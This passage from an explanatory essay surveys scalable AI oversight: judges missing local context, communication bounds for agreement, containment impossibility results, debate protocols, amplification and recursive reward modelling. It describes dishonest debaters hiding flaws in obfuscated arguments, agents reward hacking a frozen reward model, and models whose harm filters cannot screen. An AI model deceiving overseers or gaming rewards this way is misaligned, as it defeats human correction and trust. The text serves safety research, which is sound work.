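In a study published in October 2026, Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured how missing information affects language models' judgments of other models' answers on seven public datasets. A "blind" judge saw the answer and, on some datasets, the question. An "informed" judge also saw the material that the answer had to respect, such as a source document. Each model judged in both conditions, using the same scoring rules.

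In one case, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. The blind judge checked this reply three times and found no fault with it. Once the judge saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

The researchers also tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where guessing scores 0.5. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but was hardly better without the document. The test covered only a narrow range of models, and a much more capable judge might infer more from general knowledge. Still, no judge, however capable, can extract a fact about a particular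 hospital that is in neither its input nor its background knowledge. Local facts helped a great deal, but even the judges that had them made too many mistakes to be reliable.

In a second experiment, a system revised its answers once in response to the judge's report, and the researchers then checked the results against the known requirements or answers.

| Feedback | Requirements met in written instructions | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
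|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report from a checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On written instructions, the blind judge's feedback was worse than no feedback. It led the system to fix 90 requirements and break 331, while a bare instruction to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. Each further round of feedback made the results worse. The blind judge had not seen the instructions, which is an extreme handicap, but feedback still lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points in a follow-up on a smaller set, where only the specific requirements were hidden. An overseer that corrects agents without knowing the local rules may therefore do harm. The benefit of informed feedback was less consistent. The informed judge in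 the table made little difference on questions and arithmetic, but one from a second model family improved results on all three tasks.

The judges didn't need all the local material. In one test, the sentences most relevant to each claim made up 11% of the source, and a judge that saw only those found 98% as many errors as one with the full text, though it also made somewhat more false accusations. This is a little like Hayek's account of prices, in which a small amount of the right information can replace much more knowledge. But something has to select the relevant sentences first. When the researchers gave the judge another item's source, its false accusations rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. An overseer that applies one hospital's rules to another could make the same kind of mistake.

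The study's evidence supports its practical advice better than its theory. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they had set. Most of the numerical predictions they drew from Ashby's work failed. The tasks were also short pieces of text with known answers, which are much easier to judge than a long series of actions by an agent.

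### How much communication agreement takes

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, approaches the problem from the amount of communication that people and AI systems need before they agree. His model has five main quantities:

- M is the number of objectives.
- N is the number of agents, which includes people as well as AI systems.
- D is the size of the task space, meaning how many different states a task can be in.
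- ε is the error tolerance, or how far apart two agents' estimates may be.
- δ is the acceptable probability of failure.

Each objective gives every state of its task a score between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own starting beliefs about which states are likely, and some private information. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, uses a human called Alice and a robot called Rob to explain how agents reach agreement. Alice might send Rob her current estimate of the score. Rob rules out every state in which she would have sent a different number, updates his own estimate and sends it back. They agree on the objective when their estimates are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ. The full model requires this for every pair of agents and every objective.

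Nayebi's general lower bound states that there are objectives, task spaces and starting beliefs for which any method of communication needs

Ω(M × N² × log(1/ε)) bits.

Ω means that the requirement grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets. This worst-case bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Each of its factors has a natural interpretation. Specifying a number between 0 and 1 to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits. N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which grows roughly as N². If the M objectives have nothing in common, the agents have to settle each one separately.

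This bound can be quite small for realistic numbers. With 100 objectives, 10 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, it comes to about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, before multiplying by the constant factor. It becomes prohibitively large only if there are enormously many objectives or agents, for example if every state of the task needs its own objective.

The size of the task space is a more serious obstacle. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a patient, there are 2³⁰ possible patients, or about a billion. Nayebi proves a stronger bound for methods in which the agents first work out a shared set of starting beliefs and each message shifts the probabilities only gradually:

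Ω(M × N² × [D × ν + log(1/ε)]) bits

Here D is the size of the smallest task space, and ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. In earlier work, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that two agents who start with the same beliefs can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on D. Giving an overseer and an agent the same understanding of a setting from the start could therefore greatly reduce how much they need to communicate later.

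### Rare states and finite samples

Real agents have limited computing power, so in this part of the model they estimate one another's beliefs by drawing samples. Nayebi shows that for some tasks in which two agents' beliefs differ by ν, any sampling method of a certain type needs at least on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. If the beliefs differ about a sufficiently rare state, the number of samples grows exponentially with D.

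Random sampling can miss a rare failure. If one state in a million is dangerous, an overseer that draws a million states at random has about a 37% chance of never seeing the dangerous one. With 100,000 samples, the chance of missing it is about 90%.

Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large task space. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose, as when a cleaning robot hides the mess. His result shows that limited sampling can leave dangerous states unexamined, but whether a system exploits them depends on how it learns and what it is trying to do. The result also covers only samples drawn without searching for dangerous states, and an overseer that searches for them may find them much sooner. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the parts of the task space that matter most for safety, which requires knowing which parts those are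 in each setting.

In another of his examples, two agents have very loose standards of agreement but must also be hard to distinguish from ideal reasoners. The upper bound on the number of steps one particular method could take is a number with trillions of digits, though this doesn't rule out a faster method.

Overseeing deployments is also harder in two ways than agreeing on objectives, which is the problem Nayebi analyses. A system can share its overseer's objectives and still make a bad decision by mistake. And the agents in the basic model want to agree and report their estimates honestly, which an overseer can't assume of a system that may be trying to deceive it.

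The overseer's task is easier in other respects. Each agent has to agree with the overseer, but the agents don't all have to agree with one another, so with N agents there are about N relationships to manage instead of N². The overseer also often needs to decide only whether an action is acceptable, not score it precisely. The number of deployments doesn't correspond neatly to any quantity in the model. A million copies of one shop's assistant may share a single set of objectives, while adding one hospital may introduce many new states but no new objectives.

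### Reducing what the overseer has to check

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and that anything less than complete safety is inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that "impossible" can mean either that a mathematical proof rules something out under stated assumptions or that the speaker can't see how to do it. Ashby's and Nayebi's results are of the mathematical kind, so designers can look for ways to make the assumptions false.

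An overseer can prevent some problems from arising. If it has four responses to eight kinds of problem, removing the permissions that lead to four of them leaves four responses for four kinds of problem. Ashby's law then no longer rules out a good outcome in every case. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who has to watch an opponent closely and parry each attack, with a tortoise, whose shell protects it from many kinds of blow without any information about them. Denying an agent access to a payment system works like the shell, since the overseer doesn't need to know what the agent might have bought.

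Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* likewise notes that this kind of buffering reduces variety without having to match it. It gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment by making its random movements more or less frequent. This simple defence is usually enough for a bacterium, but a defence that usually works is not very reassuring if one failure could be catastrophic.

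Restrictions also make the system less useful. If the eight kinds of problem come from eight equally common kinds of task, prohibiting four of those kinds of task halves the work the system can do. The value lost may be much more than half, because the tasks that are hardest to oversee may be the ones for which people wanted a superintelligence. Limiting speed also reduces what the system can do. Gholinejad points out that a software project can hold its agents to the rate at which people can review their changes, but it then loses much of the work the agents could have done.

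Gholinejad proposes that people check a project's governing decisions and contracts, while automated gates check each change against them. A contract is an agreement between parts of a system, such as which unit one part uses when it sends a measurement to another. There are far fewer contracts than changes, and the contracts change less often.

His model estimates how many changes based on out-of-date knowledge would escape review:

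changes that escape = r × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ] × (1 − ρ × d)

Here r is the number of changes, k is how many facts each change relies on, and s is the chance that any one of those facts is out of date. The share of changes that people review is ρ, and d is the chance that a review catches the problem. Take his illustrative values of k = 5, s = 5% and d = 80%, and suppose that people can review 200 changes a week:

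| Changes per week | Based on an outdated fact | Escape human review | Escape a gate that checks every change and catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 226 | 190 | 23 |
| 2,000 | 452 | 416 | 45 |

Human reviewers catch about 36 of these changes a week however many the agents produce, whereas the gate catches more as the volume grows.

These figures come from assumptions, and Gholinejad reports no measured benefit from the tool he built on this idea. Not every change based on an outdated fact is wrong. The gate's 90% also assumes the contracts are current, because a wrong change passes the gate if the contract is wrong in the same way. In the first version of his tool, the agent itself does the review against the contracts, so this part of oversight still depends on the agent's judgement.

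Nayebi similarly recommends agreeing on a small set of the most important objectives instead of trying to encode every human value. Whoever chooses the set, or writes the contracts, must still understand the settings well enough to know what they can safely leave out. If a hospital rule blocks every dose above a fixed limit, the overseer doesn't have to know each patient, but the rule also blocks the higher dose that an unusual patient needs. The hospital can let a nurse who knows the patient override the rule, but the overseer then has to judge whether the nurse was right.

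## Debate: judging answers the overseer could not have found

An overseer with every relevant fact may still be unable to work out the right decision. Often it doesn't have to, because checking an answer can take much less work than finding one. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 24 divisions, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

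Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of problem. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe some NP problems are far harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it.

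*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks by how people can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise success when they see it. Some answers are hard even to check, because they may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. For example, it is hard to check a claim that a large program has no security holes, since the program could pass any number of tests and still have one. The paper proposed debate for answers that people can't check unaided.

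### What no automatic checker can do

Examining a system's code once to establish that it will never do harm would spare an overseer from judging its decisions one at a time, but no automatic method can correctly decide this for every program. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out such a method for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

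Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this kind of reasoning to superintelligence. They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that a perfect harm checker exists and derive a contradiction:

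1. Take any program, T, and any input for it.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. The harm checker could therefore determine whether T stops, for any T. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

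The standard proof of Rice's theorem follows the same pattern, with other behaviour in place of the harmful step. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces this proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can always contain it, meaning stop it whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise. They also accept that approximate methods may work. In the best case, an overseer's error rate could be arbitrarily small but never zero.

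Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs face a different limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there can be models whose harmful behaviour no filter much weaker than the model can reliably screen out.

All of these are worst-case results. They show that some program or model would defeat the checker, but a developer doesn't have to build that one. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes this point with a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what it will do, even though Rice proved that no procedure can do this for every program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove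 Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that developers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs, which would remove an assumption the containment result depends on. It concedes that what a complex program will do may still be very hard to predict in practice.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest two ways to use this freedom. Developers could start with components proved to behave acceptably and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. Or they could run a judging function on every output and replace any that fails with a safe default. The second method works for any model that is certain to stop, so the researchers also propose capping the number of steps an agent can take in a loop. But the judging function must be able to tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, which is the overseer's original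 problem.

A problem that a computer can solve in principle may also take far too long. A model with a fixed input of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

An overseer can also avoid the impossibility results by refusing whatever it can't verify. It will then block some harmless actions, but it no longer has to classify every action correctly. The practical difficulty is verifying enough useful actions without using too many resources.

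### How a debate works

Debate tries to lower the cost of judging an answer by making a second AI system look for what is wrong with it. The procedure that Irving and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements to support their own answer or attack a claim the other has made.
4. The dispute narrows until it depends on something the judge can check.
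5. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates debate with a large pull request. One debater writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder goes through the function line by line to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes a line that calls a library (ready-made code from elsewhere). When the coder cites the library's documentation, the reviewer replies that the company is running a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs.

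The judge can ignore the rest of the pull request because the debate follows a single line of argument. A full case for the code would branch into thousands of claims, each with its own objections and replies. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move is good, since that depends on every way the game could continue. But if two strong players finish the game from that position, the amateur can count the score, which is evidence about the move. Likewise, the outcome of one line of argument is evidence about the whole case only if both debaters are good at choosing what to say.

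The rules are stricter than in an ordinary argument. A debater loses if it abandons its answer for a better one or if its opponent successfully attacks any one of its claims. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, though, because both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope training will teach both to be honest, since a liar gives its opponent something to expose. This depends on their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can establish whether it holds in a particular setting.

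Whether honesty wins may also depend on details of the rules. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters who answer one after another and mainly want the human to choose their answer, but slightly prefer the human to be wrong. The evidence slightly favours the truth. The debaters all give the true answer if their number is even and the false one if it is odd. The model allows only two possible answers and assumes perfect strategic reasoning, so it is a poor guide to how many debaters to use, but it shows that competition doesn't guarantee honesty.

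### What a debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to polynomial time could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more. One example is finding the best move in a game of limited length, which requires considering every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on.

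Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle such a large problem. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 78,499. The other, Bob, makes her say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two numbers must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions, the range contains a single number, so the judge only has to check some addition and test whether that number is prime, instead of examining a million numbers.

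The theorem assumes perfect debaters. Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows how many primes it should contain, and counting them in a much larger range might take an impossible amount of computing power. Irving and colleagues therefore present the result as an analogy. The result shows that a judge's limits need not restrict what a debate can settle, but it doesn't show that anyone can train debaters this good.

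It also replaces the human judge with an algorithm that never makes a mistake. People tend to accept an argument more readily if they already believe its conclusion, and a debater could exploit this. A judge may also fail to understand the last step of a debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof of several thousand pages, which the debaters might narrow to a single inference that uses concepts the judge has never met. Possible remedies include training judges and taking a majority vote among several, but a vote won't correct a prejudice the judges share.

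### How little the judge has to read

A judge with limited time also needs to know how much of the debate to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure called debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the debate and the original input together, to be certain of reaching the right yes-or-no answer.

Part of their analysis treats a computation as a circuit made of gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one according to a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1. They then use a method called cross-examination:

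1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob names one gate whose output, he claims, doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, the output Alice gave for it and its two inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have broken the rule at one gate or more, because a circuit with the right input and no mistakes gives the right answer. An honest Bob can name one of those gates. If Alice has made no mistakes, every gate Bob could name will pass the check. (Bob can also win by pointing at the final gate if the output Alice wrote there contradicts her own answer.)

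In a circuit with s gates, it takes log₂(s) bits to say which gate Bob means. The gate's output and two inputs add three more:

bits the judge must read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The judge therefore has to read at most 40 + 3 = 43 bits for a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, or about 1.1 trillion. Doubling the circuit's size would add only one bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. They conclude that a million-bit input requires only about 20 queries, however complex the problem, which is a stronger claim than they prove. Twenty is roughly the minimum when the answer depends on all million bits, and the maximum still rises with the size of the circuit that computes the answer. If that circuit has 2⁴⁰ gates, the judge still needs only between 20 and 43 queries.

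Debate saves the judge time but may require a lot of storage and computation. Alice has to write down one bit for every gate, or about 137 gigabytes for 2⁴⁰ gates. Both debaters also have unlimited computing power, so Bob finds her mistake however much computation that takes.

A more basic difficulty is that people don't usually judge by reading bits. Whether a gate has followed its rule is a fact someone can check in an instant, but judging whether a letter to a patient is misleading depends on what the words mean and what the patient already knows. Two careful people may disagree, and one step of the judgement could take minutes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to count questions about human values, what happens when debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models would need as few checks as the theory predicts.

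### Flaws that nobody can find

When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Suppose the dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of them false. If the opponent has to choose a step at random, it will pick the false one in only one debate out of 1,000 and lose the rest.

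Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose unplanned in experiments Beth Barnes described in 2020, so they think debaters in some settings would probably come to use such arguments during training.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers a way round the problem with a form of debate in which the debater arguing for the right answer can win with limited computing power. However, debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form people could judge. In the pull-request example, the coder would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works before the reviewer questioned any of it.

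Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets the debaters go into detail only where they disagree. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice hides a mistake so well that neither of them can locate it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any particular probability is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does.

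But Bob can sometimes defeat a true argument in the same way. An honest argument might have 1,000 steps, all of which must be right. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right and treats the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a tiny doubt about each step makes a true conclusion look improbable.

An honest Alice can therefore be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the probability of the main claim. If she can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. That is reasonable when a rejection does little harm, as with a pull request that can wait, but rejecting a correct treatment could harm a patient.

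The first version of the main theorem contained a mistake in the definition of stability, which three researchers, now co-authors of the paper, found and fixed. The corrected guarantee still has two weaknesses. It holds only on average over many questions, so Bob may lose on a particular one. Bob's best strategy also depends on how Alice plays.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In its example, Alice's claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them are sound and support her claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 are, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. He picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of choosing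 a paper she is wrong about. After 10 independent picks, he has about a 95% chance of having found at least one.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a mistake about one paper could overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets him win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is about 4 when two-thirds of the papers support the claim. If the debaters break a claim down through d levels, each as sensitive as ρ allows, then:

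chance of catching a false answer in one debate ≥ 1 ÷ ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. About 190 debates would raise that chance to 95%, and a person would judge at most one claim in each. If every claim breaks into 99 smaller ones, checking the whole bottom level would mean judging 99³ claims, or about 970,000.

They also prove that this is close to the best possible result for a protocol that can obtain people's verdicts but has no information about how they reach them. The number of verdicts such a protocol needs grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ. Further progress would therefore require some knowledge of how people judge.

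The protocol helps least with claims that many things are all true. The sensitivity of such a claim, ρ, equals the number of things. If Alice says that none of an agent's 1,000 messages disclosed a secret, ρ is 1,000, and if exactly one did, a random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The judge can run thousands of checks or reject the claim outright as too sensitive to settle with a few. Many safety claims have this form, because the overseer wants to know that nothing went badly wrong.

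### What experiments have shown

Irving and colleagues ran the first test of debate without using language at all. They took pictures of handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST and showed each picture to two AI debaters but not to the judge, a small neural network. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had seen four or six of them. The judge's accuracy was as follows:

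| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, any wrong digit counts as a win for the liar | Debate, both sides name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column probably overstates how much debate helped, because the judge chose among ten digits without a debate but between only two once each side had named one. This was partly offset because the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them fooled the judge. The middle column is a closer comparison, since the judge again chose among ten digits, and there debate raised accuracy by 11.5 and 15 percentage points.

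The debaters had an advantage over the judge because they could see the picture. Irving and colleagues wanted to study judges who reason less well than the debaters, but AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks, so they used debaters who knew more than the judge instead. Debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose a misleading one. The experiment shows that opponents can inform a judge by choosing which true facts to reveal. It didn't test whether debate helps a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

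"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a game in which two people debate whether a photograph hidden from a human judge shows a cat or a dog. Each debater can reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest side usually won in informal play, but the paper leaves formal experiments for later. This test, too, relied on hiding information from the judge.

Li and colleagues cite three later studies of debate in ordinary language, by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024), as some evidence that debate helps certain limited judges check language models' work more accurately. These studies predate the protocols with the strongest guarantees, so we can't tell from them whether real models could follow those protocols. Li and colleagues also mention a 2025 project that trained models in mathematics with a similar method, in which one model criticised a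 proof and another criticised the criticism. Mathematics suits debate because a proof consists of steps with agreed rules, whereas an agent's decision about a bank's client has few such steps.

### More decisions and missing facts

Debate answers part of the argument that a single overseer can't keep up. If it works, the overseer can judge some decisions that it could never have made or checked alone, but each of those decisions needs its own debate.

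The earlier estimate of 5,000 reviewers allowed 30 seconds for each action. Suppose instead that debate let a reviewer settle any action by reading 43 bits, at one second per bit. This is very optimistic, but the same agents would still need

30,000 agents × 20 actions per hour × 43 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 7,200 reviewers.

Debate increases the review workload for actions that would otherwise take 30 seconds to review, but reduces the number of reviewers from 50,000 to 7,200 for actions that would take five minutes. In both cases, twice as many actions would need twice as many reviewers.

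Irving and colleagues suggest reducing the number of debates that people must judge by training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They expect this to be feasible because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, so the model wouldn't have to be as capable as the debaters. The overseer could then run as many copies, but they might all have the same blind spot.

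The other option is to hold debates only during training. An agent that acts in the world would need one debate per action during training but none afterwards, so the amount of human work would no longer grow with the number of deployments. However, the overseer would be relying on the system to behave as well in new settings as it did in training. Irving and colleagues say that debate isn't designed to solve that problem and would have to be combined with other methods.

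Debate can help with local knowledge when the facts are on record but the record is too long for the judge to read. A debater can show the judge the one line in a patient's notes that matters, and its opponent can point out a later entry that contradicts it. The judge still needs a way to confirm that the lines are genuine. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody shows the judge the coin, however clever the debaters are.

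The pull-request debate ended well because the judge could look up which version of the library the company was running. But if a nurse is the only person who knows why a patient needs an unusual dose, and she hasn't written it down, the debaters have no evidence to show the judge unless someone asks her.

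## Amplification and recursive reward modelling: dividing a judgement into parts

Amplification divides a case among AI helpers, so the overseer only has to ask the right questions and combine the answers. Together the helpers cover the whole case, whereas debaters examine only one disputed point.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. One person can't take in everything that bears on the choice, and the city would need about ten years to find out how well a design worked. But an overseer could ask one helper to compare the costs, another to compare how useful the designs would be, and a third to look for risks. Each question divides into smaller ones. Cost, for example, covers construction, maintenance and disruption to the city.

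Iterated amplification turns this way of working into a training procedure:

1. The overseer takes a question and breaks it into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the current AI model answer the smaller questions.
3. The overseer combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Engineers train the model to give that answer directly, without the smaller questions. This step is distillation.
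5. The cycle starts again with the improved model.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the method, condenses the cycle into a formula, in which H is the human overseer:

new model = Distil(Amplify(H, current model))

At first the model's answers are useless, so the overseer can answer only questions that need no help, and the model learns to copy those answers. Once the model can answer easy questions, the overseer can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too.

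One task in the 2018 experiments shows how this builds up. A table lists where each of 64 items moves in a shuffle, and the question is where a certain item will be after 40 identical shuffles. The overseer can answer without looking at the whole table by asking where the item will be after 20 shuffles, and then where an item starting from that position will be after 20 more. Answers from a model that can handle 20 shuffles can therefore be used to train a model to handle 40.

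A program learning to play Go can be scored by the result of each game, but iterated amplification has no such outside score. The way the overseer divides questions and combines answers entirely determines what counts as a good answer. In the transit example, the overseer has to decide how much money a shorter journey is worth.

### A person consulting copies of themselves

In the idealised version of amplification, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves rather than an AI model, and each copy can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, explains that a model trained to imitate the amplified overseer would match HCH only with unlimited data, unlimited training time and an infinitely large model.

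Even a small part of HCH would involve a huge number of people. If each person asks b questions and the questions go d levels down, then

number of questions at the bottom level = bᵈ

If each person divides their question into ten, six levels of division produce a million questions at the bottom. Including the levels above, the tree contains about 1.1 million people. If each worked for 15 minutes, answering the top question would take about 278,000 hours of work.

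If the tree never ends, the definition may not determine the answer. A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), where the definition was posted, objected that many different sets of answers might fit it, some of them weird. Suppose the person handles a certain question by asking a copy the same question and repeating the reply. The definition then allows every copy to say yes or every copy to say no. A finite tree doesn't have this problem, because the people at the bottom must answer without help.

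### What distillation saves

Distillation avoids building the whole tree. In each round the overseer asks only ten questions, but the model's answers draw on what it learned in earlier rounds. Each round adds roughly one level, so six successful rounds would approximate the tree with a million questions at the bottom. Each training example would still require only ten answers from the model and one person to combine them. The finished model needs to generate only one answer to a user's question.

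The overseer doesn't have to produce every training example either. Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate how the overseer divides questions and combines answers. Learning to imitate the overseer takes far fewer examples than learning the whole task. On their five tasks, they consulted the overseer 6,000 to 24,000 times, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. If each example took a person two minutes, 24,000 would take 800 hours and ten million would take over 330,000 hours.

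Distillation could greatly reduce the reasoning needed for oversight. The earlier estimate was 30,000 agents each taking 20 actions an hour, or 600,000 actions in total. Splitting each judgement into ten questions, and each of those into ten more, would take 111 pieces of reasoning per action, or about 67 million an hour. A distilled overseer would give one verdict per action, or 600,000 an hour, and people would work only on its training. But this helps only if the distilled model judges as the slow process would, and nobody can check that for each verdict without running the slow process again.

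### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, applies the same idea to rating an agent's work. In ordinary reward modelling, a user rates what an agent has done, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the agent learns by trial and error to earn high predicted ratings. The recursive version repeats this with help:

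1. The user trains a first agent on tasks simple enough to rate unaided.
2. The first agent helps the user rate a second agent's work on harder tasks.
3. The second agent helps the user rate a third agent's work, and so on.

Suppose the user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the helpers by rating their work in the same way.

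Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification, but it differs from the version in the 2018 experiments, where the model learned to copy the answer that the overseer and helpers had put together. In their method, the agent writes the whole novel and can use any method, while the user and helpers judge only the result, so the agent may find approaches that neither the user nor the helpers would have thought of.

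The agent may also find ways to score well without doing good work. In one experiment with Atari games, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted score rose throughout training while the real game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommend that the user keep rating the agent's work for as long as training lasts, so that the reward model can learn about such tricks.

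The user also has to divide the evaluation into parts that together cover everything that matters. If nobody checks the novel for plagiarism, the agent has no reason to avoid it. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list the aspects to evaluate and another look for omissions, which could catch many gaps but not those that both agents overlook.

The method assumes that an outcome is easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions. An agent that says only "yes, this code is safe" has not made the code easier for the user to check. They expect that asking for an explanation will usually solve this problem, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to write.

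### How mistakes add up

Dividing a judgement creates more places for it to go wrong. Suppose it has 100 parts, helpers get each part right 99% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the final judgement is right only if every part is right:

chance that the final judgement is right = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Redundancy can fix much of this. If three helpers answer each part and the overseer takes the majority answer, a part goes wrong only when at least two helpers are wrong. That happens about 0.03% of the time, so the chance that all 100 parts are right rises to about 97%, for three times the work.

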